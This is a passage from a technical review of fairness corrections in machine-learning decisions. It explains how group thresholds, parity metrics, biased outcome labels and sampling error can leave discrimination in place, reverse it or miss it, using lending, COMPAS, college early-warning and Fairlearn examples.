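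Decision-makers can also discriminate by treating people equally within strata. Žliobaitė (2015), in *A survey on measuring indirect discrimination in machine learning*, gives the example of redlining, in which banks refused loans to everyone in certain neighbourhoods. People in the same neighbourhood got the same answer whatever their race, but the excluded neighbourhoods had far more non-white residents than average. The survey therefore adds a second condition, that rates may differ between strata only as much as legitimate characteristics justify. It calls finding and justifying those differences "non-trivial and very challenging".

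Suppose the imaginary university gave medicine few places because its managers regarded medicine as a women's subject. The 12 "explained" points would then be discrimination, and a correction within programmes would leave them all in place. But raising women's rates in both programmes would still be a poor remedy, because it would not help the 200 men who also face medicine's low rate, and it would favour women in computer science, who don't face it. The university could instead accept 30% of applicants in each programme. It would still admit 600 people, the overall gap would be zero, and men and women in the same programme would have the same chance.

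Often the organisation doesn't control the factor. Grabowicz, Perello and Mishra (2022), in *Marrying Fairness and Explainability in Supervised Learning*, consider a bank that uses applicants' salaries when employers have underpaid some of them because of their race. They recommend that the bank's model use an estimate of what each salary would have been without the discrimination, based for example on the applicant's skills. A group-specific threshold is a cruder way to do the same thing. If underpayment lowers every group B applicant's score by 0.05, lowering B's threshold by 0.05 restores a common standard. Among people with the same salary, B applicants would then get more loans than A applicants. The stratum formula would count this as reverse discrimination, even though the lower threshold correctly offsets the effect of underpayment.

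There are two good replies to this. First, an underpaid applicant has less money for repayments, whatever the reason, so a bank that lends as if the salary were higher may cause more defaults, which hurt the borrowers as well as the bank. This reply is weaker in hiring, where an employer wants to know about skill and an unfairly low past salary is a bad measure of it. Second, closing the whole gap treats a factor as completely tainted by discrimination even if it is only partly tainted. If discrimination accounts for 4 of the 12 explained points, removing all 12 overshoots by 8.

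Neither side can win this argument from the scores and outcomes alone, as Hardt and colleagues' pair of identical-looking cases showed. An organisation needs evidence about how the factor came to differ between the groups. It should also choose its factors before it sees how much of the gap each one explains. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2020), in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated*, propose a conditional measure of this kind as a baseline for EU discrimination cases, but leave the courts to decide what counts as a justification.

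### Why the parity measures conflict

Even when nobody disputes the strata, the organisation still has to choose which rate to equalize. The definitions of the rates tie precision to the others:

precision / (1 − precision) = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [true positive rate / false positive rate]

The bank with 200 applicants had a base rate of 60%, a true positive rate of 75% and a false positive rate of 12.5%. The right-hand side is 1.5 × 6 = 9, so precision is 90%. If a second group has the same true and false positive rates but a base rate of 40%, the right-hand side falls to 4. Precision is then 80%, and the group's selection rate is 37.5% instead of 50%. The bank satisfies equalized odds but still has a gap of 10 percentage points in precision and 12.5 points in selection rates.

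If the bank raises the second group's threshold until precision in that group is also 90%, the group's selection rate falls further and its true positive rate usually falls too. The bank can't equalize precision, true positive rates and false positive rates across the groups at once unless the base rates are equal or it never approves a bad borrower.

### Equal precision can be harsher on the disadvantaged group

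Of these measures, precision is the most likely to produce a correction in an unexpected direction. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* explains why for *calibrated* scores, where, for example, 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 turn out to have the outcome. A group's precision is then the average score of its members who reach the threshold. If a privileged group has many high scores and a disadvantaged group has many low ones, the privileged group has the higher precision at a common threshold. To equalize precision, a lender has to approve more of the privileged group's lower-scoring applicants or fewer applicants from the disadvantaged group. In the paper's illustration, both groups have a precision of 77%, and the disadvantaged group faces the higher threshold.

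The same reasoning explains why equalizing precision is stricter on Black defendants in the COMPAS data. They tend to have higher risk scores, so they get a lower threshold for being labelled high risk. *From Soft Classifiers to Hard Decisions* tested two thresholds per group on 3,175 Black and 2,103 white defendants, and passed the cases between the thresholds, fewer than 20% of the total, to another decision-maker. This roughly equalized both precision and the share of correct predictions among people labelled low risk.

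In *Enforcing Group Fairness in Algorithmic Decision Making* (2022), Baumann, Hannák and Heitz studied what a decision-maker would do if it had to meet one of these criteria but otherwise pursued its own interests. They trained their own model on COMPAS data and gave different weights to the two possible mistakes, detaining someone who would not reoffend and releasing someone who would. The table shows the best thresholds in two of their cases. The last column gives the *false omission rate*, here the share of released people who reoffend. Each cell gives the figure for white defendants first, then the figure for all others.

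| More serious mistake (by a factor of ten) | Requirement | Thresholds for detention | Precision | Reoffending among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongly releasing | None | 0.15 / 0.15 | 42% / 50% | 11% / 11% |
| Wrongly releasing | Equal precision | 0.27 / 0.05 | 49% / 49% | 18% / 3% |
| Wrongly detaining | None | 0.85 / 0.85 | 92% / 92% | 38% / 46% |
| Wrongly detaining | Equal reoffending among those released | 0.98 / 0.62 | 99% / 76% | 40% / 40% |

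In both cases, the common threshold already equalized one measure, and equalizing the other made it unequal, by 15 points in the first case and 23 points in the second. In the first case, the decision-maker would detain almost every non-white defendant and release white defendants at five times the risk score. An auditor who looked only at precision would record the change as an improvement, because the gap in precision fell from 8 points to zero.

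A decision-maker that maximises its own weighted total would make these choices. A court or a bank could meet the same requirement in other ways, but it would still have an incentive to make these choices, so a regulator who demands equal precision shouldn't assume that organisations will meet it by treating the disadvantaged group better.

### Excluding a group's best applicants

Baumann and colleagues report an odd result for an imaginary bank that gains 7 from every repaid loan and loses 3 on every default. Without a fairness requirement, the bank should lend to everyone whose chance of repayment is above 30%. The base rate of repayment is 60% in group 1 and 39% in group 0. When the groups are the same size, requiring equal precision leads the bank to raise the threshold for group 0 to 44% and lower it for group 1 to 8%.

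When group 1 is only a tenth as large as group 0, the bank sets a threshold of 0.37 for group 0. In group 1, it lends to everyone with a score up to 0.84 and refuses everyone above that, even though they are the most likely to repay.

Raising the threshold for group 0, the larger group, would turn away many profitable customers, so the bank settles on a precision of 56% for both groups. But lending to everybody in group 1 would already give a precision of 60% there, and an ordinary threshold can only raise that figure because it rejects the weakest applicants. To bring precision down to 56%, the bank has to reject the strongest applicants in group 1.

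Baumann and colleagues prove the general rule for large groups with scores spread over the whole range. Fixing the precision target also fixes the average profit per loan, so a bank that profits at that precision wants to make as many loans as it can. It does this by accepting everyone above a cut-off if the target is higher than the group's base rate, and everyone *below* a cut-off if the target is lower. They also show that requiring both equal precision and equal false omission rates forces the decision-maker, in every group but one, to pass over some people in favour of others with lower scores.

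An organisation should reject any precision target that is below the base rate of even one group. It should also require that nobody loses out to a lower-scoring member of their own group. Equal selection rates and equal opportunity don't create this problem, because the best rule for either is always an ordinary threshold in each group.

### Equal selection rates can add errors

Raising a group's selection rate does a different kind of harm. If the invented lender's scores are accurate, lowering group B's threshold from 0.60 to 0.50 adds 150 loans to people whose chance of repaying is between 50% and 60%. Between 60 and 75 of those loans will default. This equalizes the selection rates, but a larger share of B's borrowers default.

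The one-sided adjustment in *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* produced this effect on the Adult data. It lowered women's threshold for a predicted high income until their selection rate was about 0.8 times men's. Overall accuracy fell by a reasonable amount. The model wrongly predicted high incomes for clearly more women, but this barely affected the average because the data include fewer women than men and few people with high incomes.

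The survey also reports that "more than half" of certain predictions for women were wrong, but the wording is unclear. It probably means that most of the women the model selected did not have high incomes. If it meant that the model selected most of the women without high incomes, women's selection rate would be far too high for a ratio of 0.8.

The first reading also fits the base rates. In the data, women are 0.36 times as likely as men to have a high income. Suppose the model selects men at about the rate at which they have high incomes. With a selection ratio of 0.8, it would select women at 0.8 times that rate, but women have high incomes at only 0.36 times that rate. Even if the model found every woman with a high income, at least 55% of the women it selected would not have one. No threshold could avoid this while keeping the ratio at 0.8, unless the organisation also selected fewer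 men.

Whether these errors harm women depends on the decision. A mistaken interview invitation wastes an afternoon of the applicant's time, whereas a loan she can't repay could damage her credit for years. If the income records understate what women would earn under fair conditions, some of the decisions counted as errors are correct.

### Measuring the effect of group membership

Grabowicz and colleagues use a causal measure instead of choosing between rates. They ask how much the decisions would change if people's group changed and everything else about them stayed the same. Their *marginal direct effect* is the average decision with everyone in the population assigned to one group, minus the average with everyone assigned to the other, keeping each person's other characteristics fixed. Under this approach, a model discriminates directly if group membership affects its output, and a correction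 introduces reverse discrimination if it creates such an effect in favour of the group it was meant to help.

The invented lender uses thresholds of 0.60 for A and 0.50 for B. Its gap in selection rates is zero, but the direct effect of group membership is 13.5 points in B's favour. The lender would approve 650 of its 2,000 applicants (32.5%) if it treated them all as members of A, and 920 (46%) if it treated them all as members of B. This calculation takes the scores as given. If they underrate members of B, part or all of the 13.5 points compensates for that error.

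Grabowicz and colleagues tested existing corrections on artificial data, where they knew whether the outcome involved discrimination. In one scenario, group membership had no effect on the outcome, but a legitimate characteristic that did affect it had a correlation of 0.5 with group membership. Reweighing and a calibrated method related to that of Hardt and colleagues both used group membership to cancel out this correlation. They introduced reverse discrimination and were less accurate than the method Grabowicz and colleagues propose. The same two corrections performed relatively well in another scenario, where group membership did affect the outcome, so whether they reduce discrimination or introduce it depends on what caused the original gap.

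A direct effect of zero isn't enough either. Some of the other corrections didn't use group membership in their final decisions, but in the scenario without discrimination, they gave more weight to an irrelevant characteristic as its correlation with group membership grew. They were compensating through a proxy for the group. An auditor should therefore also check whether a correction has changed the influence of the other characteristics.

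Grabowicz and colleagues instead propose training a model with group membership included, then averaging each person's predictions over the groups. If a person would get a score of 0.7 as a member of A and 0.5 as a member of B, and the groups are equally large, the person gets 0.6 whichever group they belong to. When the data contain no discrimination, this gives the same results as an ordinary model. On COMPAS, German credit records and the Adult data, it removed the direct effect of group membership while largely preserving the influence of the characteristics most correlated with the group. Most of the other corrections left a smaller gap in selection rates but were significantly less accurate. The accuracy advantage is hard to interpret on real data, because accuracy is measured against recorded outcomes, which may themselves be biased.

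## Correcting in favour of the group that was already ahead

A correction that favours the group already ahead widens the gap from the start, so the gap never passes zero. This usually happens because the organisation has misjudged which group is behind, whether the decision helps or harms the person who gets it, or how far it can trust its outcome records.

### A rule that favoured the smaller group

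In *Fairness Theatre*, McConvey, Zhai and colleagues (2026) tested six corrections on the records of 168,550 students at a public college in Ontario, Canada. The college's early warning system estimates at enrolment how likely each student is to complete the programme in the time allowed, and advisers contact students who are predicted to struggle. The college bought the software that produces the model, and staff can't change the algorithms that the software picks.

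The researchers couldn't run the corrections on the live system, so they trained a similar model on half of the records. They used a quarter of the records to calibrate the scores and set up the corrections, and kept the last quarter, 42,138 students, for testing. After training, they treated the model as a black box, as a college that had bought one would have to.

The model predicted success for 91.6% of international students and 75.6% of domestic students, a 16-point gap in favour of international students. Two of the six corrections take the disadvantaged group as an input. One is reject-option classification, the rule from the citizens and noncitizens example, which favours that group near the threshold. *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018) introduced the other, called bias mitigation. It finds members of the disadvantaged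 group who would get a better score if they belonged to the other group, and gives the most affected of them the prediction they would have had as members of that other group.

In McConvey and colleagues' code, both methods treated the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. The college has fewer international than domestic students, so both corrections favoured international students. The last two columns of the table give the share of unsuccessful students who the model had predicted would succeed.

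| Correction | Domestic, predicted to succeed | International, predicted to succeed | Gap | Struggling domestic students missed | Struggling international students missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.6% | 91.6% | +16 points | 43.8% | 56.3% |
| Reject option, favouring the smallest group | 71.3% | 92.1% | +21 points | 38.4% | 58.2% |
| Bias mitigation, favouring the smallest group | 75.6% | 95.6% | +20 points | 43.8% | 77.3% |
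| Reject option, favouring the group with the lowest rate | 79.4% | 88.1% | +9 points | 49.9% | 46.2% |

Bias mitigation changed 706 predictions, all for international students. The rates imply that about four in five of these students did not succeed, and the correction took them off the advisers' list. Reject option widened the gap mainly by adding domestic students to the list, which accounted for about 1,050 of its 1,141 changes.

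McConvey and colleagues then reran both methods, this time favouring the group with the lowest rate of predicted success. Reject option now favoured domestic students and nearly halved the gap. Bias mitigation changed nothing, because their version worked only when the disadvantaged group was also the smaller one.

The size rule isn't part of the original bias mitigation method. Lohia and colleagues fix the privileged group in advance (for example, white people in US criminal justice), and AIF360's version of reject option makes the user name both groups. Lohia and colleagues also correct only enough people to bring the disadvantaged group's selection rate to between 0.8 and 1.25 times the other group's. At the college, the international rate was already 1.21 times the domestic one, so the original tuning might well have corrected nobody. The adapted version marked the top fifth of bias scores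 regardless of the gap, and the ratio rose to 1.26.

Bias mitigation overcorrected even when it favoured the group that was behind. Students of unknown age were the smallest age group and had the lowest rate of predicted success, but they were only about one percentage point behind the under-25s. Mitigation put them 10 points ahead.

### Why a college might not notice

The choice of group can be made in a single line of code, and someone who sees only the adjusted predictions may not know about it. Checking accuracy wouldn't reveal the problem, because accuracy stayed within half a point of its starting level under both methods. Trying the corrections on gender and age first wouldn't have exposed the problem with the rule either, because the smallest group did have the lowest rate in those cases. Advisers see only their own lists, so they are unlikely to notice when a struggling student drops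 off.

McConvey and colleagues conclude that colleges know too little to detect or override the error. This seems too strong. A college that has the scores and knows which students are international can compare the two groups' rates before and after a correction. Here, that comparison would have shown the gap growing from 16 points to 20. Detection would be much harder if the vendor applied the correction itself and sent the college only the final list.

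We can't tell from the outputs whether the original 16-point gap in predictions was unfair. The published rates imply that about 84% of international students and 66% of domestic students succeeded, so that gap was slightly smaller than the gap in outcomes. McConvey and colleagues can't say whether international students' higher rates come from bias, selective admissions or better support. They also warn that neither a group's size nor its rate of predicted success establishes that it is disadvantaged.

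### Benefits and burdens

At the college, a positive prediction means that the student is likely to succeed, so no adviser gets in touch. This spares successful students a mistaken warning, which can be stigmatising, but struggling students miss out on help. Before any correction, international students were ahead in avoiding mistaken warnings but behind in getting help. The model wrongly flagged 1.9% of successful international students, compared with 7.9% of successful domestic students, and correctly flagged 43.7% of struggling international students, compared with 56.2% of struggling domestic students.

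Bias mitigation made the shortage of help much worse, leaving only 22.7% of struggling international students on the list for help. The redirected reject option reversed the gap in help, finding 53.8% of struggling international students and 50.1% of struggling domestic ones, although it looks successful when measured by predictions of success. These rates imply that it missed about 500 more struggling domestic students and found about 280 more struggling international ones.

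A "positive" outcome can be welcome or unwelcome. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) uses the word both for a student who passes a test and for a parolee who commits a new crime. Whether a high score helps someone also depends on how the score is used. *Case Study* (2020) describes a model that predicts reoffending to offer people social services, whereas courts use similar scores to deny bail. Hispanic people were underrepresented among the 150 people with the highest scores, relative to how many of them reoffended. This was a disadvantage because the list was for offering help, but it would have been an advantage if the list had been used to decide who stayed in jail.

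Saleiro, Kuester and colleagues (2018), in *Aequitas*, a toolkit for auditing models, ask whether an intervention is assistive or punitive before choosing a fairness measure. They focus on people wrongly selected if the intervention could hurt them, and on people who needed it but missed out if it mainly helps.

A group that is ahead in one decision can be behind in another. *Towards Algorithmic Fairness by means of Instance-level Data Re-weighting* (2023) treats men as the privileged group in income and credit data, but women in the COMPAS data, where not reoffending is the favourable outcome. *AI Fairness 360* (2018) also treats women as privileged in COMPAS. An analyst who copied the privileged-group setting from an income model to a reoffending model would correct in favour of women, who were already ahead.

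The same mistake can happen in how software interprets the outcome. Holistic AI's *holisticai.bias.mitigation.RejectOptionClassification* always treats an outcome of 1 as favourable. This works if 1 means that a borrower repays, but many fraud and default models use 1 for the bad outcome.

Suppose an insurer investigates every claim with a fraud score of at least 0.60, which covers 12% of claims from group A and 20% from group B. It tells its software to favour B:

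| Outcome the software treats as favourable | B's threshold | B's claims under investigation | Gap (A minus B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No investigation | 0.60 → 0.70 | 20% → 12% | −8 → 0 points |
| Investigation | 0.60 → 0.50 | 20% → 30% | −8 → −18 points |

Letting the software identify the disadvantaged group wouldn't solve the problem. If it treated investigation as a benefit, it would classify A as disadvantaged and lower A's threshold until it flagged 20% of A's claims too. This would close the gap, but nobody in B would be better off and more people in A would be investigated.

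### When the records understate one group

An organisation can identify the right group and the right decision and still make a mistake because of its outcome records. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (Liao and Naghizadeh, 2022) models a firm that accepts or rejects people from an advantaged group A and a disadvantaged group B. The firm gains u₊ from each qualified person it accepts and loses u₋ from each unqualified one. It sets a threshold for each group to maximise its total gain, with or without a parity requirement.

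The firm learns from past records, which understate how many members of B are qualified. If someone in B with score x has a true probability γ(x) of being qualified, the records imply a probability of only

β × γ(x), where β is between 0 and 1

With β = 0.8, past decision-makers recorded one in five qualified members of B as unqualified, whatever their scores.

Without a parity requirement, the firm accepts people whose recorded probability is at least u₋ / (u₊ + u₋), so B's threshold rises and A's stays the same. In a test on US credit scores, Liao and Naghizadeh assumed that a bad loan costs ten times what a good one earns, so an applicant needs a repayment probability of at least 10/11, or about 91%. Recorded probabilities in B cannot exceed β, so once β is below 0.91 the firm rejects everyone in B. All the parity requirements they tested prevented this total exclusion.

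The requirements differ in how well they cope with the bad records, though. Suppose B has 100 qualified and 100 unqualified members, and the firm accepts 80 of the qualified and 20 of the unqualified. The records wrongly list a quarter of the qualified members as unqualified, in equal proportion among those accepted and those rejected:

| Rate for group B | Truth | Records |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 100 of 200 (50%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
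| True positive rate | 80 of 100 (80%) | 60 of 75 (80%) |
| False positive rate | 20 of 100 (20%) | 40 of 125 (32%) |

The errors don't affect the selection rate, which doesn't use the outcome records. The true positive rate stays the same because the errors reduce both its numerator and its denominator by a quarter. But the false positive rate rises, because 20 qualified people whom the firm rightly accepted are now counted as false positives.

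Suppose group A has accurate records and the same true rates as B. B's recorded false positive rate is then 12 points higher than A's, so the firm seems too lenient with B. If it raises B's threshold to equalize the recorded rates, it might accept 64 qualified and 9 unqualified members of B. The records would show 25 false positives out of 125, or 20%, the same as in A. But B's actual false positive rate would be 9%, and its true positive rate would have dropped from 80% to 64%.

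Liao and Naghizadeh prove more generally that thresholds satisfying demographic parity or equal opportunity on these records also satisfy that criterion when measured against people's true qualifications. Thresholds that equalize false positive rates on the records leave the true rates unequal. Equalized odds usually fails too, because it requires equal false positive rates. Even under demographic parity and equal opportunity, the firm sets both groups' thresholds too high because it underestimates how many people are qualified. Errors in B's records therefore cause some qualified people in A to be rejected.

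The result changes if the errors in the records favour the advantaged group instead. Suppose the records list a quarter of A's 100 unqualified members as qualified. A's true positive rate then appears to be 85 of 125, or 68%, when it is really 80%. Equal opportunity would lead the firm to lower A's threshold, although A isn't behind. This error would not affect demographic parity or equal false positive rates.

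Liao and Naghizadeh tested the theory by deliberately relabelling people, and the results mostly agree with it. When they marked qualified women in the Adult income data as unqualified, the violation of equal false positive rates grew about three times as fast as the violation of equal opportunity. Marking qualified younger applicants as unqualified in the German credit data gave a similar ratio. When they marked unqualified men in the Adult data as qualified, the violation of equal opportunity grew about twenty times as fast as the violation of equal false positive rates. The exception was marking unqualified older applicants as qualified in the German data, where equal opportunity held up well, partly because there were few such applicants to relabel.

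The good result for equal opportunity depends on the errors being equally common at every score, which may be unrealistic. If past managers mainly misjudged qualified women with middling scores, high scorers would be overrepresented among the women recorded as qualified, and B's true positive rate would look higher than it was. Liao and Naghizadeh also show that none of the three single-rate criteria is generally safe when the error is in B's scores rather than its outcomes.

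Other work supports the point that the direction of the error matters. *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions* (2022) found that false positive rates became skewed against a group when wrong labels exaggerated its fraud rate. When wrong labels brought the groups' recorded fraud rates together, the models tended to have similar error rates for both. *Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) warns that equalized odds can preserve the bias of credit records that label too few women a "good risk".

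The measured gap can even shrink while the real one grows. *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026) tested models that trace the outlines of objects in pictures, using deliberately corrupted outlines. On a dataset of faces, raising corruption from 50% to 75% reduced the measured gap between groups from 11.4 points to 10.0, but the gap measured against the clean outlines rose from 5.5 points to 17.0. Tracing outlines is very different from making loan decisions, but in either setting an organisation that relied on the measured gap could think it was making progress.

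### Checking the direction before moving a threshold

Before moving any threshold, an organisation should use data to establish which group is behind, on which decision and according to which outcome record. The insurer might write: "Among claims that two reviewers judged honest, we investigate 8% from A and 15% from B, and an investigation is a burden." This is specific enough for someone else to check. The college would need two statements, one about mistaken warnings and one about missed help, and would have to decide which matters more. McConvey and colleagues recommend involving students and staff in defining disadvantage, which seems sensible because a different group is behind on each measure.

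The organisation can then apply a small version of the correction to past records and see whether the gap narrows. This trial would have caught the college's two misdirected corrections and the insurer's reversed outcome. It wouldn't catch bad labels, because it uses the same records as the correction.

To check the labels, reviewers who don't know people's groups can re-examine a random sample of outcomes from each group. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a guide to how accurate the labels need to be. For gaps in qualification rates and in accuracy, the true gap is at most ω if the measured gap is at most ω/2 and label errors shift the groups' rates by amounts that differ by at most ω/2. For example, the true gap is at most 6 percentage points if the measured gap and the difference between the shifts are each at most 3 points.

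The organisation may have no outcomes to re-examine for people it rejected, so it has to judge which error is more likely. If it suspects that the records miss qualified members of B, equal opportunity is a safer basis for thresholds than equal false positive rates. If it suspects that the records overrate members of A, equal false positive rates are safer. Demographic parity is less sensitive to both errors, but it can overcorrect when part of the gap has a legitimate explanation.

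## Thresholds that reach parity in testing and miss it on new data

An organisation can choose the right gap, correct it in the right direction, stop exactly at the crossing point and still cause a reversal, because it estimates that point from a sample of past cases and the point will be different for future ones. The sample may be too small, the model may have trained on the same records, or the people it scores after launch may differ from those it was tested on.

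### How far chance can move a gap

Suppose a clinic wants its screening model to find the same share of ill patients in two groups. It has records of 50 ill patients from each group, and the model finds about 70% of them. The *standard error* of the gap is the typical distance between the gap in a sample of this size and the true gap:

standard error = √[R_A(1 − R_A)/n_A + R_B(1 − R_B)/n_B]

R is a group's true positive rate and n is the number of its members who have the illness. If two groups each have a rate of 0.7 and 50 cases, the standard error of the difference between their rates is 9.2 percentage points.

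If the clinic now lowers group B's threshold until the gap in the sample is exactly zero, the true gap will equal the sample's error, which is as likely to put B ahead as behind. If the errors follow a normal distribution, there is about a 14% chance that B ends up more than 10 points ahead.

| People with the illness in each group | Standard error of the gap | Chance of a reversal above 5 points | Chance of a reversal above 10 points |
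|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 9.2 points | 29% | 14% |
| 200 | 4.6 points | 14% | 1.5% |
| 1,000 | 2.0 points | 0.7% | Under one in a million |

These figures are approximate. They assume that patients are independent, that future patients resemble past ones, and that the model didn't train on these records. They also treat the rates as continuous, although with 50 cases each rate moves in steps of 2 percentage points.

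Checking the thresholds on another 50 cases per group adds more sampling error. The gap in the new sample has a standard error of about 13 points, so the clinic would measure a reversal of more than 10 points 22% of the time. The clinic can therefore conclude little from one bad follow-up result of this size.

The precision of a true positive rate depends on how many people have the outcome, and a group of 1,000 patients contains only 50 cases if the illness affects 5% of them. Most of the error in the estimated gap between two groups comes from the one with fewer cases. With 1,000 cases in A and 50 in B, the standard error of the gap is still 6.6 points, and collecting more data on A would hardly reduce it. Selection rates are calculated from everyone in a group, so the invented lender can estimate its gap more precisely. With 1,000 applicants in each group and selection rates of 40%, the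 standard error is 2.2 points.

### One threshold tool on eight evaluations

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested how well Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer works on new records. This widely available tool sets group-specific thresholds on the scores of a finished model. Narla applied it to logistic regression, random forests (which average many decision trees) and gradient boosting (which adds trees one at a time to correct earlier mistakes).

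Each cell in the table gives the highest group's selection rate minus the lowest group's, in percentage points, before and after the tool's correction, which was meant to equalize the rates. Narla didn't run the tool on random forests in three of the evaluations.

| Evaluation | Groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Race | 54.5 → 71.4 | 56.8 → 71.4 | 85.7 → 57.1 |
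| Income (US census survey) | Race | 30.1 → 34.8 | 29.0 → 19.3 | 30.2 → 37.3 |
| Passing the bar exam, version 1 | Race | 32.9 → 1.1 | – | 35.1 → 3.0 |
| Passing the bar exam, version 2 | Race | 32.9 → 1.0 | 33.6 → 1.2 | 34.2 → 1.4 |
| School maths results | Sex | 21.2 → 1.0 | 23.5 → 36.3 | 23.7 → 21.5 |
| Use of health care | Race | 6.9 → 1.3 | 8.9 → 25.3 | 9.2 → 1.3 |
| Default on consumer loans | Income quarter | 1.8 → 1.9 | – | 2.4 → 1.8 |
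| Default on agricultural loans | Type of business | 0.5 → 1.6 | – | 0.9 → 3.1 |

The gap narrowed in 9 of the 14 model-dataset pairs where it began above 20 points, and widened in 3 of the 4 where it began below 5 points. The two bar exam evaluations use the same 18,692 records, prepared differently, so the eight evaluations come from seven data sources. Counting those records once changes the 9 of 14 to 6 of 11 or 7 of 12, depending on the version kept.

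In a second experiment, Narla set the tool to equalized odds. The largest gap in error rates narrowed in 15 of the 21 pairs but widened for both agricultural models. Identical runs also gave different results, because the tool makes some decisions at random. Fixing the tool's own random seed solved this, and anyone comparing thresholds before and after an update should do the same.

### Two checks on the failures

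All five of the tool's apparent failures when there is a large gap to close disappear under one of two checks. Without these checks, the tool appears to fail in more than a third of such cases.

One check is to set a minimum group size, because Fairlearn's measure includes every group, however small. The COMPAS test data contain 1,235 people, including seven Asian defendants and one Native American defendant. A group of one can only have a rate of 0% or 100%. After the correction, the gaps in COMPAS were 71.4, 71.4 and 57.1 percentage points. These equal five, five and four sevenths, so they are almost certainly differences between the rate for that one defendant and the rate for the seven Asian defendants. The census test data have a similar problem, with groups of five and 25 people among 20,000.

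When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 test records, the gap narrowed for all six models:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Random forest | Gradient boosting |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 38.5 → 18.7 | 20.2 → 16.3 | 36.1 → 20.0 |
| Census income | 30.1 → 11.4 | 27.6 → 17.7 | 30.2 → 7.8 |

This removes four of the five failures, but most of the remaining gaps are large. It also removes eight defendants from the COMPAS results. An organisation that sets a minimum size should still list the small groups and their sizes, since a threshold can harm them even if no one can measure the harm.

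In the other check, the tool sets its thresholds on held-out data. In the main experiment, it set them on the same records that had trained the model, as Fairlearn's examples do. This is a particular problem for random forests, which can nearly memorise their training data. The forests classified 100% of the training records correctly in the school data and 99.6% in the health data, so their scores for those people were a poor guide to their scores for anyone new.

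Narla then set aside a quarter of the training records for choosing the thresholds. In the school data, the random forest's gap fell from 23.5 to 0.7 points instead of rising to 36.3. In the health data, it fell from 8.6 to 3.7 instead of rising to 25.3. The other two kinds of model still improved on these datasets, but by less than before, perhaps because they had fewer records to learn from.

The 0.7-point gap is partly luck, because the school data cover only 395 pupils. If Narla tested on a fifth of them, as with the COMPAS and census data, the test set had about 40 pupils of each sex and the gap had a standard error of around 11 points. The difference between 0.7 and 36.3 is probably too large to be chance, but another 79 pupils would be unlikely to show near-perfect parity.

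### When the starting gap is already small

Neither check explains why three of the four smallest gaps grew. The increase in consumer lending was only a tenth of a point. The other two increases were in the agricultural models, and the explanation there is more complicated than a correction widening the gap it was meant to narrow.

With gradient boosting, the model initially predicted default for partnerships 0.653 times as often as for corporations. After the correction, the ratio was 1.042, a small reversal. The two rates differed by less than one percentage point both before and after, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates across all business types more than tripled, from 0.9 to 3.1 points. At least one other business type must therefore have had the highest or lowest rate after the correction. An auditor who checked only the ratio between partnerships and corporations would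 have concluded that the correction worked.

The predicted default rate also rose for every type of business, from about 2% to between 16% and 19%, although only 5% of the loans defaulted. The same thing happened on a larger scale in consumer lending. Gradient boosting originally flagged the poorest quarter of borrowers 2.778 times as often as the richest quarter, and the correction reduced this ratio to 0.973. But the corrected model predicted default for about 40% of borrowers in every income group, while the original model had flagged under 4% and the true default rate was 20%. A lender that acted on these predictions would achieve parity by refusing far more people in all four groups.

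The parity requirement explains at most part of this. The original models flagged a borrower when the estimated chance of default reached 50%, while the tool looked for thresholds with the best balanced accuracy. When 20% of borrowers default, this measure gives each defaulter as much weight as four repayers. With accurate scores, the best common threshold is then 20%, so the number of flags would have risen sharply without any attempt at fairness. Narla acknowledges that the comparison changes two things at once and that no run in the study separates them.

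This also affects the result for small gaps. A model that flags 2% of businesses can hardly produce a large gap, and gaps due to chance are also smaller at low rates. In a group of 1,000, the standard error of a rate is 0.4 points at 2% and 1.2 points at 17%. Some of the growth in the agricultural gap may come from a higher flagging rate.

Narla proposes that a starting gap above 20 points suggests group thresholds will help, and that one below 5 points suggests they may do harm. The first claim is well supported once the two checks are in place. The second relies mainly on two models of one set of agricultural loans, where the groups are types of business, not people. It is still sensible to be wary of correcting a small gap, but sampling error is a better reason than these four pairs.

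### Better results in four public programmes

Lamba, Rodolfa and Ghani (2021), in *An Empirical Comparison of Bias Reduction Methods on Real-World Problems*, found group thresholds much more dependable. They studied four cases in which an organisation can help only a fixed number of people or projects:

| Setting | What the model predicts | Number selected | Groups compared by |
|---|---|---|---|
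| Johnson County, Kansas | Return to jail among people with mental health needs | 500 | Race |
| San Jose, California | Housing violations | 500 | Median income |
| El Salvador | Pupils leaving school | 10,000 | Age relative to school grade |
| DonorsChoose, a US charity site | Classroom projects that miss their funding target | 1,000 | Poverty level |

Before correction, the groups' true positive rates differed by 30% to 100% in relative terms. The researchers used one period's data to choose how many people to select from each group, then applied those numbers to the next period. This improved fairness in all four settings and removed the disparity in most of them, with a negligible loss of precision. Resampling the training data, removing the protected characteristic and adding a fairness constraint during training were much less consistent.

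Testing on a later period is stricter than Narla's random split because conditions have had time to change. The method also guards against a general rise in scores. If every score drifts upwards, a fixed threshold selects more and more people, but a rule such as "75 Black and 25 white people out of 100" still selects the same number from each group. The rule can still go out of date if need rises in one group and falls in the other.

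The size of the data probably helped too. The Salvadoran cohorts contained about 300,000 pupils a year, and about a quarter of pupils leave school, so there were roughly 75,000 true cases a year, enough to make sampling error tiny. Lamba and colleagues also reported averages over several periods, and a disparity that averages zero could still have favoured different groups in different years.

In San Jose, the smallest dataset with 4,593 properties, the bias reversed when the researchers trained a separate model for each group and then set thresholds to equalize the true positive rates. Precision also fell considerably. Ordinary group thresholds did not produce this reversal. The researchers suggest that choosing the best of many models on a small group tends to pick one that did well on those records by chance, so its true positive rate looks too high and the thresholds select too few people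 from that group in the next period.

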